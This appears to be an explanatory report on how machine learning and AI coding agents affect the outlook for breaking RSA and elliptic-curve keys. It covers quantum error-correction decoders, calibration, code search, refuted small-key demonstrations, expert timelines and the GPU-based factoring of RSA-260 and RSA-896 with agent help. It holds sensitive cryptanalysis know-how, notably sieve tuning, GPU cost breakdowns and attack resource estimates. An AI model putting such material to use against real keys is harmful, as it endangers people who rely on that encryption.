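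Tesseract, a conventional decoder that searches for the most likely error, did better still, with a Λ of 9.1, but it can take up to a second to decode one short experiment. In simulation, then, learned decoders are mainly useful because they come close to the best known accuracy at a usable speed, and an attacker with unlimited decoding time would gain little from them.

A weak baseline can make a gain look very large. NVIDIA advertises a neural network that, combined with a conventional decoder, cuts simulated errors by a factor of 348 for a distance-31 colour code, an alternative to the surface code. The baseline is Chromobius, a fast decoder that gives up much of the code's accuracy.

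Some of the improvement in decoders needs no machine learning. Dueñez and colleagues rewrote published decoders in a language that exposed their settings. Changing one decoder's settings made it 41 times faster, although less accurate, before any evolutionary search had begun.

**Training at large distances.** When a code works better, a neural decoder has fewer failures to learn from. Senior and colleagues specialised their network for distance 23 using three billion simulated examples, which total 3.6 × 10^11 cycles. At the finished decoder's error rate, that many cycles would contain only about 26 failures. They found that the network still learned from examples it already got right, but that training became harder at the largest distances. Gu and colleagues avoid much of the problem by training on noisier simulations, where failures are common. Their network then works at lower noise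 without retraining.

Neither approach supplies real data for large codes. Google fine-tuned AlphaQubit 2 on recordings from its Willow chip, but nobody can make such recordings at distance 25 until there is a chip large enough to run a code of that distance.

It is also hard to show that a learned decoder is reliable enough. Matching provably corrects every combination of up to (d − 1)/2 errors, while a neural network might consistently fail to correct some rare small pattern. Gu and colleagues saw no sign of this down to a logical error rate of 2 × 10^-11, but attacks need rates at least a hundred times lower. Senior and colleagues found a slight loss of accuracy at distances 19 and 23 in simulations of up to a million cycles, while one run of Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 would take 43 billion. Nearly all these tests only store a logical qubit, but an attack also has to compute with it.

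### Keeping pace with the machine

A decoder for an attack needs enough throughput to process cycles as fast as the machine runs them. It also needs low latency, meaning a short delay between the last measurement and the decoder's answer, because some operations cannot start without that answer.

Clifford gates can usually go ahead while software keeps track of the corrections. A T gate has to wait for the decoder, because it would turn an uncorrected error into a more complicated one. If the decoder processes data more slowly than the machine produces it, these waits get longer and longer. Suppose the decoder takes 1.1 microseconds to process the data from each one-microsecond cycle. While it works through one backlog, the machine produces another that is 10% larger, so the wait grows by 10% at each T gate that depends on the previous one. Starting from 10 microseconds, the wait would reach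 about half an hour after 200 such gates, and an attack needs many millions of them.

*Controller-decoder system requirements derived by implementing Shor's algorithm with surface code*, by Kurman, Ella and colleagues, works out the requirements for a tiny case, factoring 21 with a five-qubit logical circuit. They translated the circuit into surface-code operations and then into physical gates, and simulated the whole computation. The loop from measurement through decoding to the next operation had to finish within tens of microseconds. They achieved this by dividing the work among several decoders with fast links between them. About 1,000 physical qubits with an error rate of 0.1% would be enough. Kurman and colleagues work for Quantum Machines, which makes controllers for quantum computers, but nobody disputes the need for a fast loop, which follows from the T gates.

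The best hardware evidence for a learned decoder in a real-time error-correction loop comes from a distance-3 surface code. In *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 17 qubits of a 66-qubit superconducting chip and ran their neural network on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. The network decoded each cycle in 124 nanoseconds, and the whole loop took 550 nanoseconds of the 1,250-nanosecond cycle. The logical error rate was 6.9% per cycle, compared with 7.2% for a matching decoder run afterwards, a difference within the uncertainties. The experiment shows that the loop works, but the error rate is far too high for any long computation. Yang and colleagues expect that current FPGAs could support their design up to about distance 13.

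Rapids, the decoder by Jin and colleagues, builds on Cascade. It replaces most multiplications with simpler shifts and additions, and gives each layer its own circuit, so all layers work at once, each on a different cycle. With simulated errors at distance 19, it keeps up with a one-microsecond cycle on a single FPGA. The latency is 20 microseconds, or 13 with two FPGAs, and Jin and colleagues estimate 6.5 for a custom chip.

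Google assumes a reaction time of 10 microseconds for its 18-minute attack on secp256k1. A reaction time of 20 microseconds would lengthen the attack to 35 minutes. Senior and colleagues report latencies of up to 500 microseconds for AlphaQubit 2-RT. With a 500-microsecond reaction time, the attack would take nearly 15 hours, even though the decoder's throughput is sufficient at distance 11.

The decoders also add to the machine's size. Each distance-19 FPGA decoder draws about 250 watts, so the 1,600 logical qubits in Gidney's design for RSA-2048 would need about 400 kilowatts for decoding alone. Custom chips might reduce this to 16 kilowatts. Both figures would be higher at distance 25.

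Cascade takes 40 microseconds per cycle on a graphics processor, which is already fast enough for trapped ions and neutral atoms, whose cycles last milliseconds. On 2 December 2026, Quantinuum announced that its ion-based Helios machine had completed a fault-tolerant logical computation with real-time decoding on NVIDIA processors (Ur Rehman, 2026, *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*). *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding for Quantum Fault Tolerance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this was a small-scale demonstration on 98 qubits and that the final decoding for its most complex test, of a Toffoli gate, took place offline.

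### Adjusting the controls while error correction runs

A superconducting chip carries out gates using microwave and other control pulses, whose frequencies and strengths engineers have to calibrate. The best settings drift over time. In earlier experiments, engineers stopped the error correction to recalibrate, which would be a serious problem for an attack that has to run for 12 hours without a break.

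*Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind, 2025) shows how to use error-correction checks for calibration. The system makes small random changes to all the control settings at once, runs some cycles of error correction, and counts how often the checks detect an error. It then shifts the settings towards those that caused fewer detections and repeats.

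Detections are a better score for tuning than the logical error rate because they are frequent and each check depends only on nearby gates. Logical errors are rare, and the correct logical state is unknown in the middle of a computation. In the distance-5 experiment, a check depended on about 300 of the more than 1,000 settings, so the system could work out which changes had helped. The system needs only an average and a spread for each setting, not a neural network.

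Google ran the experiments on a Willow chip, with two main results:

- *Fine-tuning.* Engineers first calibrated the chip as well as they could by conventional means. Reinforcement learning then reduced the logical error rate by about another 20%, in five runs each on a distance-5 surface code and a distance-5 colour code.
- *Drift.* The team deliberately made several settings drift. Compared with fixed settings, reinforcement learning reduced the average logical error rate by 24% and its fluctuations by a factor of 2.4. Adjusting the decoder as well raised these figures to 31% and 3.5, but this step relies on measuring the logical error rate, so it would be hard to use during a real computation.

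A 20% reduction in the logical error rate at distance 5 would mean a larger reduction at larger distances. At distance 5, the logical error rate varies with the cube of the physical error rate, so physical errors must have fallen by about 7%. If they fell by the same amount at every distance, a Λ of 2.0 would rise to 2.15. The distance needed for a logical error rate of 10^-13 would then fall from 79 to 71, which saves 19% of the physical qubits.

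With the tuned settings and AlphaQubit 2 as the decoder, the distance-7 surface code reached a logical error rate of 0.077% per cycle, which is 1.85 times lower than the 0.143% in Google's 2024 experiment. The 20% reduction from tuning explains only a factor of 1.25, so most of the improvement probably came from better hardware, conventional calibration and decoding.

The experiments used many short runs, each starting with a fresh logical state. In a long computation, the random changes that the system needs for learning would cause errors. Google simulated this at distance 3 and found that learning still gave a net benefit if the drift had a period of more than about 150 rounds of learning. In another simulation, learning took no more rounds for a distance-15 code with almost 40,000 settings than for smaller codes. That is encouraging for large machines, but nobody has yet tuned a chip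 this way during a computation whose result mattered.

### Searching for codes and for ways to check them

Automated search for quantum error-correcting codes predates the language models now used for it. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) cites reinforcement-learning searches going back to 2018, and the review *Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that found codes with simple checks and far fewer physical qubits than earlier codes.

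Bivariate bicycle codes are a family of LDPC codes devised by people, so a language model searching within this family starts from human work. The best-known member stores 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits with distance 12, and has 144 checks. With one more qubit for each check, it uses 24 physical qubits per logical qubit, about a twelfth of what a surface code of the same distance needs.

Liu and Marquardt gave their language model more freedom by letting it rewrite the programs that construct the codes. It could change the underlying mathematical group, the shape of the table that defines a code, or the rule for filling in that table. The search improved on published codes in some size ranges, and exact calculations confirmed the distances of the best codes it found. All of these results come from calculation or simulation.

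A code also needs a schedule, the order in which each check qubit interacts with its data qubits. If a check qubit fails halfway through, the error can spread to several data qubits, which is called a hook error. A bad order lines these errors up so that fewer faults can flip the logical qubit. Choosing a better order can therefore lower the logical error rate without adding qubits.

*AlphaSyndrome* (2026) looks for schedules with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of choices and spends more time on the promising ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Syndrome Extraction* (2026) reports logical error rates averaging 25.9% below AlphaSyndrome's and 71.7% below those of PropHunt, a tool that finds and removes ambiguous patterns of faults. The largest reduction was 97.8%, for a distance-15 surface code. The searches took at most half an hour.

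Those comparisons are all with other automatic tools. For the surface code, AlphaSyndrome only matched Google's hand-designed schedules, so the gain over what Google already uses is likely to be smaller than 97.8%. The average error reduction of 25.9% would also save only a modest number of qubits, because increasing the distance by two would reduce errors by 50% even on a chip with a Λ of only 2.0.

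### Layout and magic states

Packing surface-code patches more densely saves space but leaves fewer corridors for lattice surgery, so operations have to wait for one another. Among Litinski's hand-designed layouts, the most compact uses about one and a half patches per logical qubit, and the fastest uses slightly more than two.

*O3LS* (2026) automates the search for denser layouts. It rejects any layout in which some patch has no path to the corridors. It favours layouts where many patches expose both types of edge to a corridor, because lattice surgery needs access to both, but penalises those that use too much boundary to do so. *Demand-Driven Routing Space for Lattice-Surgery Compilation* (2026) addresses the same problem and cites placement and routing methods from ordinary chip design. Such tools calculate results for machines that have not been built. They measure layouts in patches,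 so the results apply at any code distance.

Layout search can do little to reduce the qubit counts in the best attack estimates. In Gidney's design for RSA-2048, the workspace around the factories uses about 73,000 physical qubits, so removing all of it would shrink the machine by only 8%. Automated layout could help more by shortening the attack's runtime or saving months of manual design work.

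The factories that supply magic states take up another 97,000 qubits in the same design, about 11% of the total. TechCentral.ie's *Google improves reliability of quantum computers with more efficient technique* says preparing these states can use almost 95% of a machine's capacity, but this figure does not apply to Gidney's design, which already uses the newer method, cultivation.

Google has tested magic state cultivation on a Willow chip. According to TechCentral.ie, it reduced errors by a factor of about 40 and produced states with a reliability of 99.99%. *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning provided the final calibration, and Google's paper on the control system credits reinforcement learning with a tenfold improvement in the error rate of the states and in how many attempts survive the checks. This is machine learning's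 most direct contribution to a component that attacks need.

The experiment mainly supports an assumption that Gidney had already made, so it does not lower his estimate. An error rate of one in 10,000 is still far too high for a run with 0.7 billion Toffoli gates. A larger machine would have to cultivate better states or combine several into a cleaner one. Cultivation discards failed attempts, so the states arrive at irregular times, which complicates the schedule. *Harvest* (2026) is one of the compilers now being designed around magic-state production.

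### Improvements that serve every use

Decoders and calibrated chips work the same way whether the logical qubits are used to break a key or simulate a molecule. *Evolving Quantum Error-Correcting Encodings for Molecular Simulation* (2026) uses the same kind of language-model search as the code searches, but to find ways to represent a molecule's electrons with better protection against errors.

A smaller point-addition circuit for secp256k1 has few uses besides attacking that curve, so researchers can at least debate whether to publish it. But keeping a better decoder secret would hold back every application of quantum computers, including chemistry, along with attacks. Companies that build quantum computers have strong commercial reasons to improve error correction even if nobody intends to break a key, and an attacker who gained access to such a machine would get those improvements without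 developing them.

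## Quantum attacks that have been run on real machines

No existing quantum computer comes close to breaking a key in use. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts that year's best machines at 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and at most about a hundred logical ones. The table compares leading demonstrations with Google's attack on secp256k1, whose 1,200-qubit version would run for about 1.4 billion cycles.

| Measure | Demonstrated by late 2026 | Needed for secp256k1 |
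|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits | About 1,200 | 12,000 to 500,000, depending on the hardware |
| Error rate of a two-qubit gate | 0.08% | About 0.1% |
| Logical error rate per cycle | 5 × 10^-6, for one stored qubit | About 10^-13 |
| Logical qubits in one computation | 70 | 1,200 |
| Expensive gates in one computation | 468 T gates | Up to 90 million Toffoli gates |

Only the gate error rate is already good enough, and the demonstrated figures come from several different machines.

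### Storing and computing with logical qubits

The lowest logical error rate in the table comes from Helios, Quantinuum's 98-qubit trapped-ion machine. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) gives typical error rates of 0.08% for Helios's two-qubit gates and 0.05% for moving an ion between layers of gates. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026), Lavasani, Reed and colleagues stored a logical qubit on Helios in colour codes of distance 3, 5 and 7. The logical error rate fell about 12-fold each time the distance increased by two, compared with roughly twofold on Google's Willow chip. The figure for distance 7 is based on three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be from 3 to 9 in a million.

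If the factor of 12 held for larger codes, a distance of 21 would reduce the error rate to about 10^-13. A code of distance d takes (3d² − 1)/2 physical qubits, including those for the checks, so each logical qubit would need 661, compared with about 10,000 on Willow. Google's attack uses 1,200 logical qubits, so it would still need nearly 800,000 physical qubits, not counting any for magic states. Helios has room for one logical qubit at distance 7. Its cycles also take milliseconds, so an attack that takes minutes on Google's assumed chip would take weeks on Helios.

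The record factor of 12 came from Tesseract, the accurate but slow conventional decoder, not from machine learning. On the same data, two neural networks reached factors of 7 and 8, and Frontier, a conventional decoder fast enough to keep up with the machine, reached 11. Laser pulses that return stray ions to their working states helped much more than the choice of decoder, cutting the logical error rate eightfold at distance 5.

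Computing with logical qubits causes more errors than storing them. At distance 5, logical two-qubit Clifford gates on Helios failed about 7 times in 100,000, roughly twice the storage error rate per cycle. *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, who said it remains to be seen whether errors stay as rare in more complex operations. In the real-time decoding experiment that Quantinuum (2026) announced on 2 December, the decoder guided seven decisions during the computation, while an attack would need many millions of them.

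IBM (2026) has run one of the largest logical computations, using 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates. It sampled from a random-looking distribution that classical computers cannot easily reproduce, a task that does not help with factoring. The encoding lowered error rates tenfold, but an attack needs them to fall by a factor of billions.

According to Asianet Newsable's *INFQ Stock Surges After Infleqtion Solves Key Technical Hurdle* (2026), Infleqtion entangled 30 logical qubits using 80 physical ones, with help from an AI-assisted discovery that halved the number of physical gates in one key logical operation. The saving is useful, but the encoding uses fewer than three physical qubits per logical qubit, so it can probably do little more than detect errors.

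### Factoring 15 and 21

In 2001 researchers factored 15 on a machine that used nuclear spins as qubits. Gidney (2025) argues in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?* that nobody has properly factored 21 since. The circuit for 15 took about 20 two-qubit gates, while his circuit for 21 takes 2,405.

Nearly all the work in a factoring circuit is a series of multiplications modulo N, about 2n of them for an n-bit number. Each multiplier is the square of the previous one. Starting from g = 2, the multipliers are

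- for 15: 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1
- for 21: 2, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4

Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so six of the eight multiplications for factoring 15 can be skipped, but none of the ten for factoring 21 can. The first multiplication takes almost no computation in both cases because it always starts from 1.

That leaves a single multiplication by 4 for 15, which can be done by rotating bits. Doubling a four-bit number modulo 15 rotates its bits one place to the left. For example, 11 is 1011 in binary, and doubling it gives 22, which is 7 modulo 15, or 0111. Multiplying by 4 rotates the bits twice, which takes two conditional swaps. This shortcut doesn't work modulo 21, where the best circuit Gidney knows for multiplying by 4 takes 41 Toffoli gates. At 41 gates each, the nine remaining multiplications take 369.

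Even that figure depends on automated search. Noah Shutty and Sid Madhuk helped to find the 41-gate circuit with what Gidney calls expensive computer searches. He thinks that factoring 21 would take 500 times as many gates as factoring 15 with only as much optimisation as is plausible for large numbers.

At one error per thousand gates, only about one run in 11 of the circuit for factoring 21 would finish without an error. Gidney considers error correction the most plausible way to run the circuit, but error correction could easily multiply the number of qubits by another hundred.

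Several papers nevertheless report factoring 21, and *No One Has Secretly Broken RSA-2048 or RSA-4096* counts a 2012 experiment as the record. Gidney rejects all the cases he knows of because their circuits skip the multiplications. The powers of 2 modulo 21 are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 11, and then 1 again. Someone who knows this can label the six values 0 to 5 and build a small circuit that steps through the labels. The machine then finds a period of 6, but the designer had to know that period to build the circuit and could already have used it to calculate the factors.

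In the most extreme version, the designer uses the factors to pick a g whose square is 1 modulo N. Two qubits are then enough for a number of any size, and one deliberately absurd demonstration "factored" a number with 6,021 digits. The five-qubit circuit for 21 that Kurman and colleagues simulated must also use a shortcut, because storing a number modulo 21 takes all five qubits and leaves none for the exponent.

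Machine learning can recover somewhat more from noisy runs. *Theory-Informed Quantum Error Mitigation for Shor Order Finding with Fourier Neural Operators* (2026) uses a neural network to clean up the distribution of readings. In simulations of general modular arithmetic, this raised the share of correct periods from 19% to 34%. On 101 circuits that use the same bit rotation as the circuit for 15, it raised the number of correct answers from 35 to 53. The method works only if some signal survives the noise. A computation with billions of gates and one error per thousand gates would contain millions of errors, and no usable signal would remain.

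### The Q-Day Prize

Project Eleven, a startup that sells tools for moving to post-quantum cryptography, offered one bitcoin, worth about $77,000, to whoever broke the largest elliptic-curve key on a quantum computer. In April 2026 it gave the prize to Giancarlo Lelli for recovering a 15-bit key with an IBM machine. Yuval Adam then replaced the quantum computer in Lelli's code with an ordinary Linux computer's random number generator. Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator* reports that this recovered the key in a comparable number of attempts.

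The test is decisive because the software accepts the right key even if it came from a lucky guess. It turns each reading into a candidate key and checks that against the public key, as a real attack would. With n possible keys, n random candidates include the right one 63% of the time, and 3n include it 95% of the time. Recovering a small key is therefore evidence of a working quantum computation only if it takes far fewer candidates than guessing does. Lelli had acknowledged in his documentation that noise alone can recover the key when there are many more readings than possible keys.

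In *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize*, Gidney (2026) writes that he warned the organisers about this when he declined to enter. He found nothing wrong with the construction of Lelli's circuit, but Lelli got the right answer for the wrong reason. Gidney adds that the entry would have given the same result in 1996, when quantum computers barely existed. The organisers at first defended the award as progress, but accepted his criticism within days.

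Other small-key demonstrations have similar problems. *Breaking a 5-Bit Elliptic Curve Key* (Tippeconnic, 2025) found the key among the top 100 results of a circuit 67,000 layers deep. A 5-bit key has at most 32 possible values, so 100 random guesses would include the right one about 96% of the time. *QPrize* (Naveh, Smoler and colleagues) recovered a 4-bit key on four machines, using a shortcut circuit with 716 two-qubit gates. The version with genuine curve arithmetic needs 105,554 gates and ran only in simulation.

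The clearest use of an AI coding tool was in a later entry, geoAlpine's *ai-quantum-cryptanalysis*. geoAlpine reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 built the whole project and recovered a 22-bit key on IBM hardware. The circuit had 124,422 two-qubit gates. At the 99.7% gate fidelity geoAlpine gives, each run would average more than 370 errors.

The first version of the entry's software found no key in 35,000 readings. A second version tried about 25 interpretations of each measured number instead of about five, and found the key 12 times. Each reading contains two such numbers, so if the software tries every combination, it tests 625 candidates per reading and about 22 million in all. There are 2.1 million possible keys, so pure noise would produce the right one about ten times. The same calculation gives an average of 0.4 hits for the first version, so both results are what one would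 expect from guessing.

geoAlpine says openly that the classical check does the essential work and that an ordinary computer can solve this case in milliseconds. It still presents the result as the largest elliptic-curve key recovered on quantum hardware. The AI's new software seems mainly to have made more guesses, which was enough to succeed because the goal was simply to recover the key. A better goal would have been to beat random numbers.

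### Two refuted claims

In March 2026, news reports said that the "JVG algorithm" brought the quantum decryption of RSA much closer. Aaronson rejected it in a blog post titled "The 'JVG algorithm' is crap", cited in *New quantum JVG algorithm* (Dušátko, 2026), a message to a cryptography mailing list. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *possible new result in quantum factorization* (2026) summarises the objection that the method relies on a classical computation that grows exponentially with the length of the number. The method works for small numbers, the largest tested being 1363, but the classical part alone would be infeasible for a 2048-bit key.

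Earlier, in December 2022, Bao Yan and colleagues claimed that 372 qubits would be enough to break RSA-2048. They extrapolated from factoring a 48-bit number with ten qubits and a largely classical method. According to *No One Has Secretly Broken RSA-2048 or RSA-4096*, Peter Shor objected that they had not addressed the running time, which could still be millions of years. The low qubit count matters little unless the qubits are shown to make the classical method faster.

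### When experts expect a machine that can break keys

Several experts now consider such a machine possible around 2030:

- **Daniel J. Bernstein, cryptographer.** In April 2026 Bernstein (2026) repeated his 2023 estimates for breaking RSA-2048: a 50% chance that a secret machine can do it by 2029, and a 50% chance that a public one can by 2032.
- **Dallaire-Demers and colleagues.** In August 2025 *Brace for impact* placed the breaking of a 256-bit curve between 2027 and 2033, under explicit assumptions about hardware.
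- **A survey of 26 experts.** Mosca and Piani, in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, published their latest results in March 2026. Yellow's *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years* gives the average probability of a key-breaking machine within ten years as 28% to 49%, the highest in the survey's seven years. Six experts put it above 70%.
- **Scott Aaronson.** *Scott Aaronson Sounds the Alarm* (2026) reports his warning of 29 April that hardware and error-correction experts he trusts think such a machine "ought to be possible by around 2029".
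- **Craig Gidney.** On 1 June 2026 Gidney put the chance of one within years at more than 10% but not more than 50%.

These judgements are not independent, since the experts read the same papers and Aaronson is passing on what others told him. Some forecasters also sell protection against the threat. Mosca, for example, runs a post-quantum security company.

Gidney, Bernstein and Aaronson do not attribute any change in the timeline to AI. Gidney points to the fall in the estimated resources needed for attacks over the past decade, and Bernstein warns against ignoring better algorithms. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, Aaronson says he began to take company roadmaps for 2028 and 2029 more seriously because several kinds of hardware had reached two-qubit gate fidelities above 99.9%.

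quantum.security attributes the rise in the survey to error-correction experiments and lower resource estimates, including Google's for elliptic curves. Google published its 2026 estimate three weeks after the survey report, however, so that paper can hardly explain the rise. The atomic design by Cain and colleagues, with its AI-found codes, also came too late for the survey. It could have influenced the experts Aaronson consulted in April, but he does not say so.

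## RSA challenge numbers factored with the help of AI agents

In September 2026, two engineers factored larger RSA numbers than anyone had publicly factored before, both with help from AI agents. They used ordinary computers and the number field sieve, so these were complete attacks, although on numbers far shorter than a typical 2,048-bit key.

The numbers come from a challenge list that RSA Laboratories began publishing in 1991. RSA-260 is named for its 260 decimal digits and is 862 bits long. Later ones are named for their length in bits, so RSA-896 has 896 bits. The company withdrew its prizes in 2007, but people kept factoring the numbers. In *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), Nadia Heninger of the University of California San Diego says that regular records are necessary to keep recommended key sizes up to date.

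Heninger was on the team that set the previous record by factoring RSA-250 in February 2020, before coding agents existed. Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, reports that the computation took roughly 2,700 core-years, with 2,450 for sieving and 250 for linear algebra.

| | RSA-250 | RSA-260 | RSA-896 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 829 bits | 862 bits | 896 bits |
| Date of the factors | 28 February 2020 | 3 September 2026 | 19 September 2026 |
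| Hardware | Tens of thousands of machines | Clusters of graphics processors | Up to 2,048 graphics processors |
| AI agents | None | Devin | Claude |

### RSA-260

On 3 September, Eric Lu, who works at Cognition, the maker of the AI coding agent Devin, posted a 130-digit number with the words "divides RSA-260". Anyone could confirm this with a single division, but Lu did not explain how he found the factor, apart from an apparent joke about paper and pencil.

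Early press coverage got the method wrong. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* presumed that Lu had tried random primes until one worked, which cannot have been the method because there are about 3 × 10^127 primes with 130 digits. It also reported that he had seemingly used no AI, though it mentioned conflicting reports.

Lu published a technical account on 9 September, which Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* summarises. He had used CADO-NFS, the same open-source program that factored RSA-250, and moved its most demanding parts to graphics processors (GPUs). These chips do thousands of simple calculations at once. The work took about 4,900 GPU-days:

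- 643 for polynomial selection
- 3,813 for sieving
- 467 for linear algebra

Because many GPUs ran in parallel, Lu had the factors about two weeks after the main computation began. He estimates the cost at about $414,000 at the market price of $3.50 per GPU-hour. Cognition paid much less because he ran the job on capacity that the company could not use for anything else.

The sieving produced 13.85 billion relations, but 40% were duplicates, which left 8.3 billion unique relations. Filtering then produced a matrix with 656 million rows, 2.3 times as many as the one for RSA-240, and 98.4 billion non-zero entries.

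The Devin agents helped write and optimise the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs. Lu stresses that the attack contains no new mathematics. He estimates that the practical cost of sieving fell to about a tenth of the best publicly known figure.

### RSA-896

Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 sixteen days after Lu's announcement. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) reports that he had help from Anthropic's model Claude and used up to 2,048 high-end GPUs. Lu's technical account had been public for ten days when Weis finished.

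RSA-896 is about 2.6 times as hard to factor as RSA-260, according to the number field sieve's running-time formula. At Lu's efficiency, factoring it would take about 12,800 GPU-days and cost $1.1 million, and 2,048 GPUs could finish in just over six days if all were in constant use. Sixteen days is therefore a plausible interval even if Weis began only after Lu's announcement, and he would not have needed a better method than Lu's.

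A third number, the 895-bit RSA-270, was factored on 12 November. The three factorisations came within ten weeks, after more than six years without a new record.

### What there is to tune in the sieve

The sieve searches for numbers that split entirely into small primes from a list called the *factor base*. The largest prime in the list is one of the most important settings, and a simplified case shows why it is hard to choose. Suppose each candidate is a single random 40-digit number. The linear algebra then needs about as many relations as there are primes in the factor base, because each prime must occur an even number of times in the final product.

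| Largest prime allowed | Share of candidates that qualify | Relations needed | Candidates to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 million | 1 in 51,000 | 325,000 | 17 billion |
| 100 million | 1 in 2,800 | 5.8 million | 16 billion |
| 10 billion | 1 in 200 | 455 million | 93 billion |

Allowing primes up to 100 million instead of 4.6 million makes relations 18 times as common, but the attacker also needs 18 times as many, so the sieving takes about as long as before. The matrix then has 18 times as many rows, and because the work of the linear algebra grows roughly with the square of the number of rows, it increases about 300-fold. Raising the limit to 10 billion makes both stages take longer.

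In the actual sieve, each candidate is a pair of numbers, one from each polynomial, and both must factor into small primes. Each polynomial has its own factor base, and the bounds on these factor bases interact with three other groups of settings.

Better polynomials produce smaller numbers. In the simplified case with primes up to 100 million, each digit removed from a candidate makes it about 40% more likely to qualify. Searching for better polynomials takes time, and it is hard to know when to stop. *Factorization of a 768-Bit RSA Modulus*, which describes the record of December 2009, reports that polynomial selection took half a year on 80 processors, about 3% of the sieving effort. That share was nearly 10% for RSA-240 and 17% for RSA-260. The best stopping point depends on the other settings, since a better polynomial saves more time when the sieving is long.

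**Sieving region.** Searching a larger range of pairs gives more relations, but pairs further out produce larger numbers, which are less likely to split. CADO-NFS therefore uses lattice sieving, which divides the search into many small jobs. Each job takes one fairly large prime and looks only at pairs where that prime divides one of the two numbers, so the part left to split is smaller. Several jobs can find the same relation, so running more jobs produces more duplicates. Enlarging the region for each job instead means searching more unpromising pairs.

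The program can also accept relations that contain a few primes above the factor-base bound, called large primes. These relations are much easier to find, but each is useful only if its large primes also appear in other relations, so that they can cancel. Raising the limit on large primes yields relations faster, but the attacker has to collect more of them before enough can be combined. The number of relations found per hour can therefore rise while the whole attack gets slower.

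The best settings also depend on the hardware. If GPUs speed up sieving more than linear algebra, it is worth sieving for longer to collect surplus relations and filter them down to a smaller matrix. Cutting the rows by 10% reduces the linear algebra work by about 19%. Settings that suited the processors of 2020 are therefore unlikely to be best for a GPU cluster, and each new version of the code requires a new search. An agent can run this search, but so can ordinary scripts, such as the filtering simulation that Thomé's group used for RSA-240.

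### GPUs, engineering and agents

Thomé told Scientific American that he expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250, or about 8,100 core-years on the processors his team used as a reference. Lu needed 13.5 GPU-years, so by that estimate each of his GPUs replaced about 600 of those processor cores.

The hardware made that possible only after someone had rewritten the software, because a GPU cannot run a program written for ordinary processors. Much of what Lu started from was human work too. The CADO-NFS developers had spent years on the polynomial search, filtering and lattice sieve, and what they had learned was available in their open-source code.

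The saving in dollars depends on the price of the old method. Sieving RSA-260 on ordinary processors would take about 64 million core-hours, and Lu's sieving cost about $320,000. The saving is tenfold if a core-hour costs about 5 cents, but only twofold if it costs 1 cent.

Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* sieves on GPUs without Lu's code. It runs the quadratic sieve, an older and slower method, entirely on GPUs, and has grown from a single GPU to a data-centre system with 1,081,344 GPU cores. The project had to solve much the same problem of spreading a sieve over thousands of small processors.

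The agents' contribution is much harder to measure. Neither record came with a comparison run without agents. A correct factor proves that the factoring succeeded, but it doesn't show who wrote the code. Cognition sells Devin and Anthropic sells Claude, so both companies benefit if people credit the agents.

The sudden run of records is weak evidence that agents helped. Thomé called RSA-260 "certainly feasible" but "not exactly low-hanging fruit". Factoring it needed only a few times the computing power of a 2020 academic project, so the long gap was probably due more to the labour involved and to how few people wanted to do it. Agents reduce that labour. But Lu and Weis also worked for AI companies, which have far more GPUs than a university group, and anyone who started after 9 September could read how Lu had done it.

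Another Cognition engineer suggested that factoring RSA-260 may have taken at least seven months. If so, the preparation took much longer than the computation, and the project as a whole was not quick, even with the agents' help. This report should be given limited weight because it came from the same confused first days as the story about random primes.

Lawrence's *quadratic sieve* describes a smaller project, in which he wrote a sieve for an inexpensive graphics card with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. After a couple of rounds, the sieve had factored some fairly large numbers, and he found the agent very good at basic coding. This fits the view that agents mainly save programming time on methods people already understand.

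Most likely, GPUs account for most of the fall in cost, and agents made it much easier for one engineer to adapt the software to GPUs. The agents' tuning may have reduced the cost further. Someone could measure its effect by running the same GPU code with CADO-NFS's ordinary settings, settings from a plain parameter search, and the agents' settings. A few hundred GPU-days of trial sieving would probably be enough, since the test would not require finishing the factorisation.

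### Speeding up one stage

Suppose agents find another tenfold saving in sieving and leave the other stages alone.

| Stage of RSA-260 | GPU-days now | GPU-days with sieving ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial selection | 643 | 643 |
| Sieving | 3,813 | 381 |
| Linear algebra | 467 | 467 |
| Total | 4,923 | 1,491 |

The total falls by a factor of only 3.3. Even if sieving took no time, the other two stages would still need 1,110 GPU-days, which limits the reduction to a factor of 4.4.

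The first tenfold saving had a larger effect. Without Lu's improvement, sieving would have taken ten times as long and the whole attack would have taken about 39,000 GPU-days, about eight times the actual total.

Retuning could push the second gain slightly above 3.3. Once sieving takes less compute, doing 20% more of it would add 76 GPU-days, and this would save compute overall if the extra relations shrank the matrix by more than about 9%. The attacker could also accept slightly worse polynomials. But linear algebra is hard to speed up because the processors have to exchange results after every multiplication, whereas sieving jobs are independent and can run on whatever machines are free.

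### From 862 bits to 1,024 and 2,048

To compare two key sizes, one can put both into the cost formula and drop its correction term. The exponent comes to 55.78 for RSA-260, 60.13 for a 1,024-bit number and 81.01 for a 2,048-bit one. The ratios are then

- for 1,024 bits: e^(60.13 − 55.78) = e^4.35, or about 80
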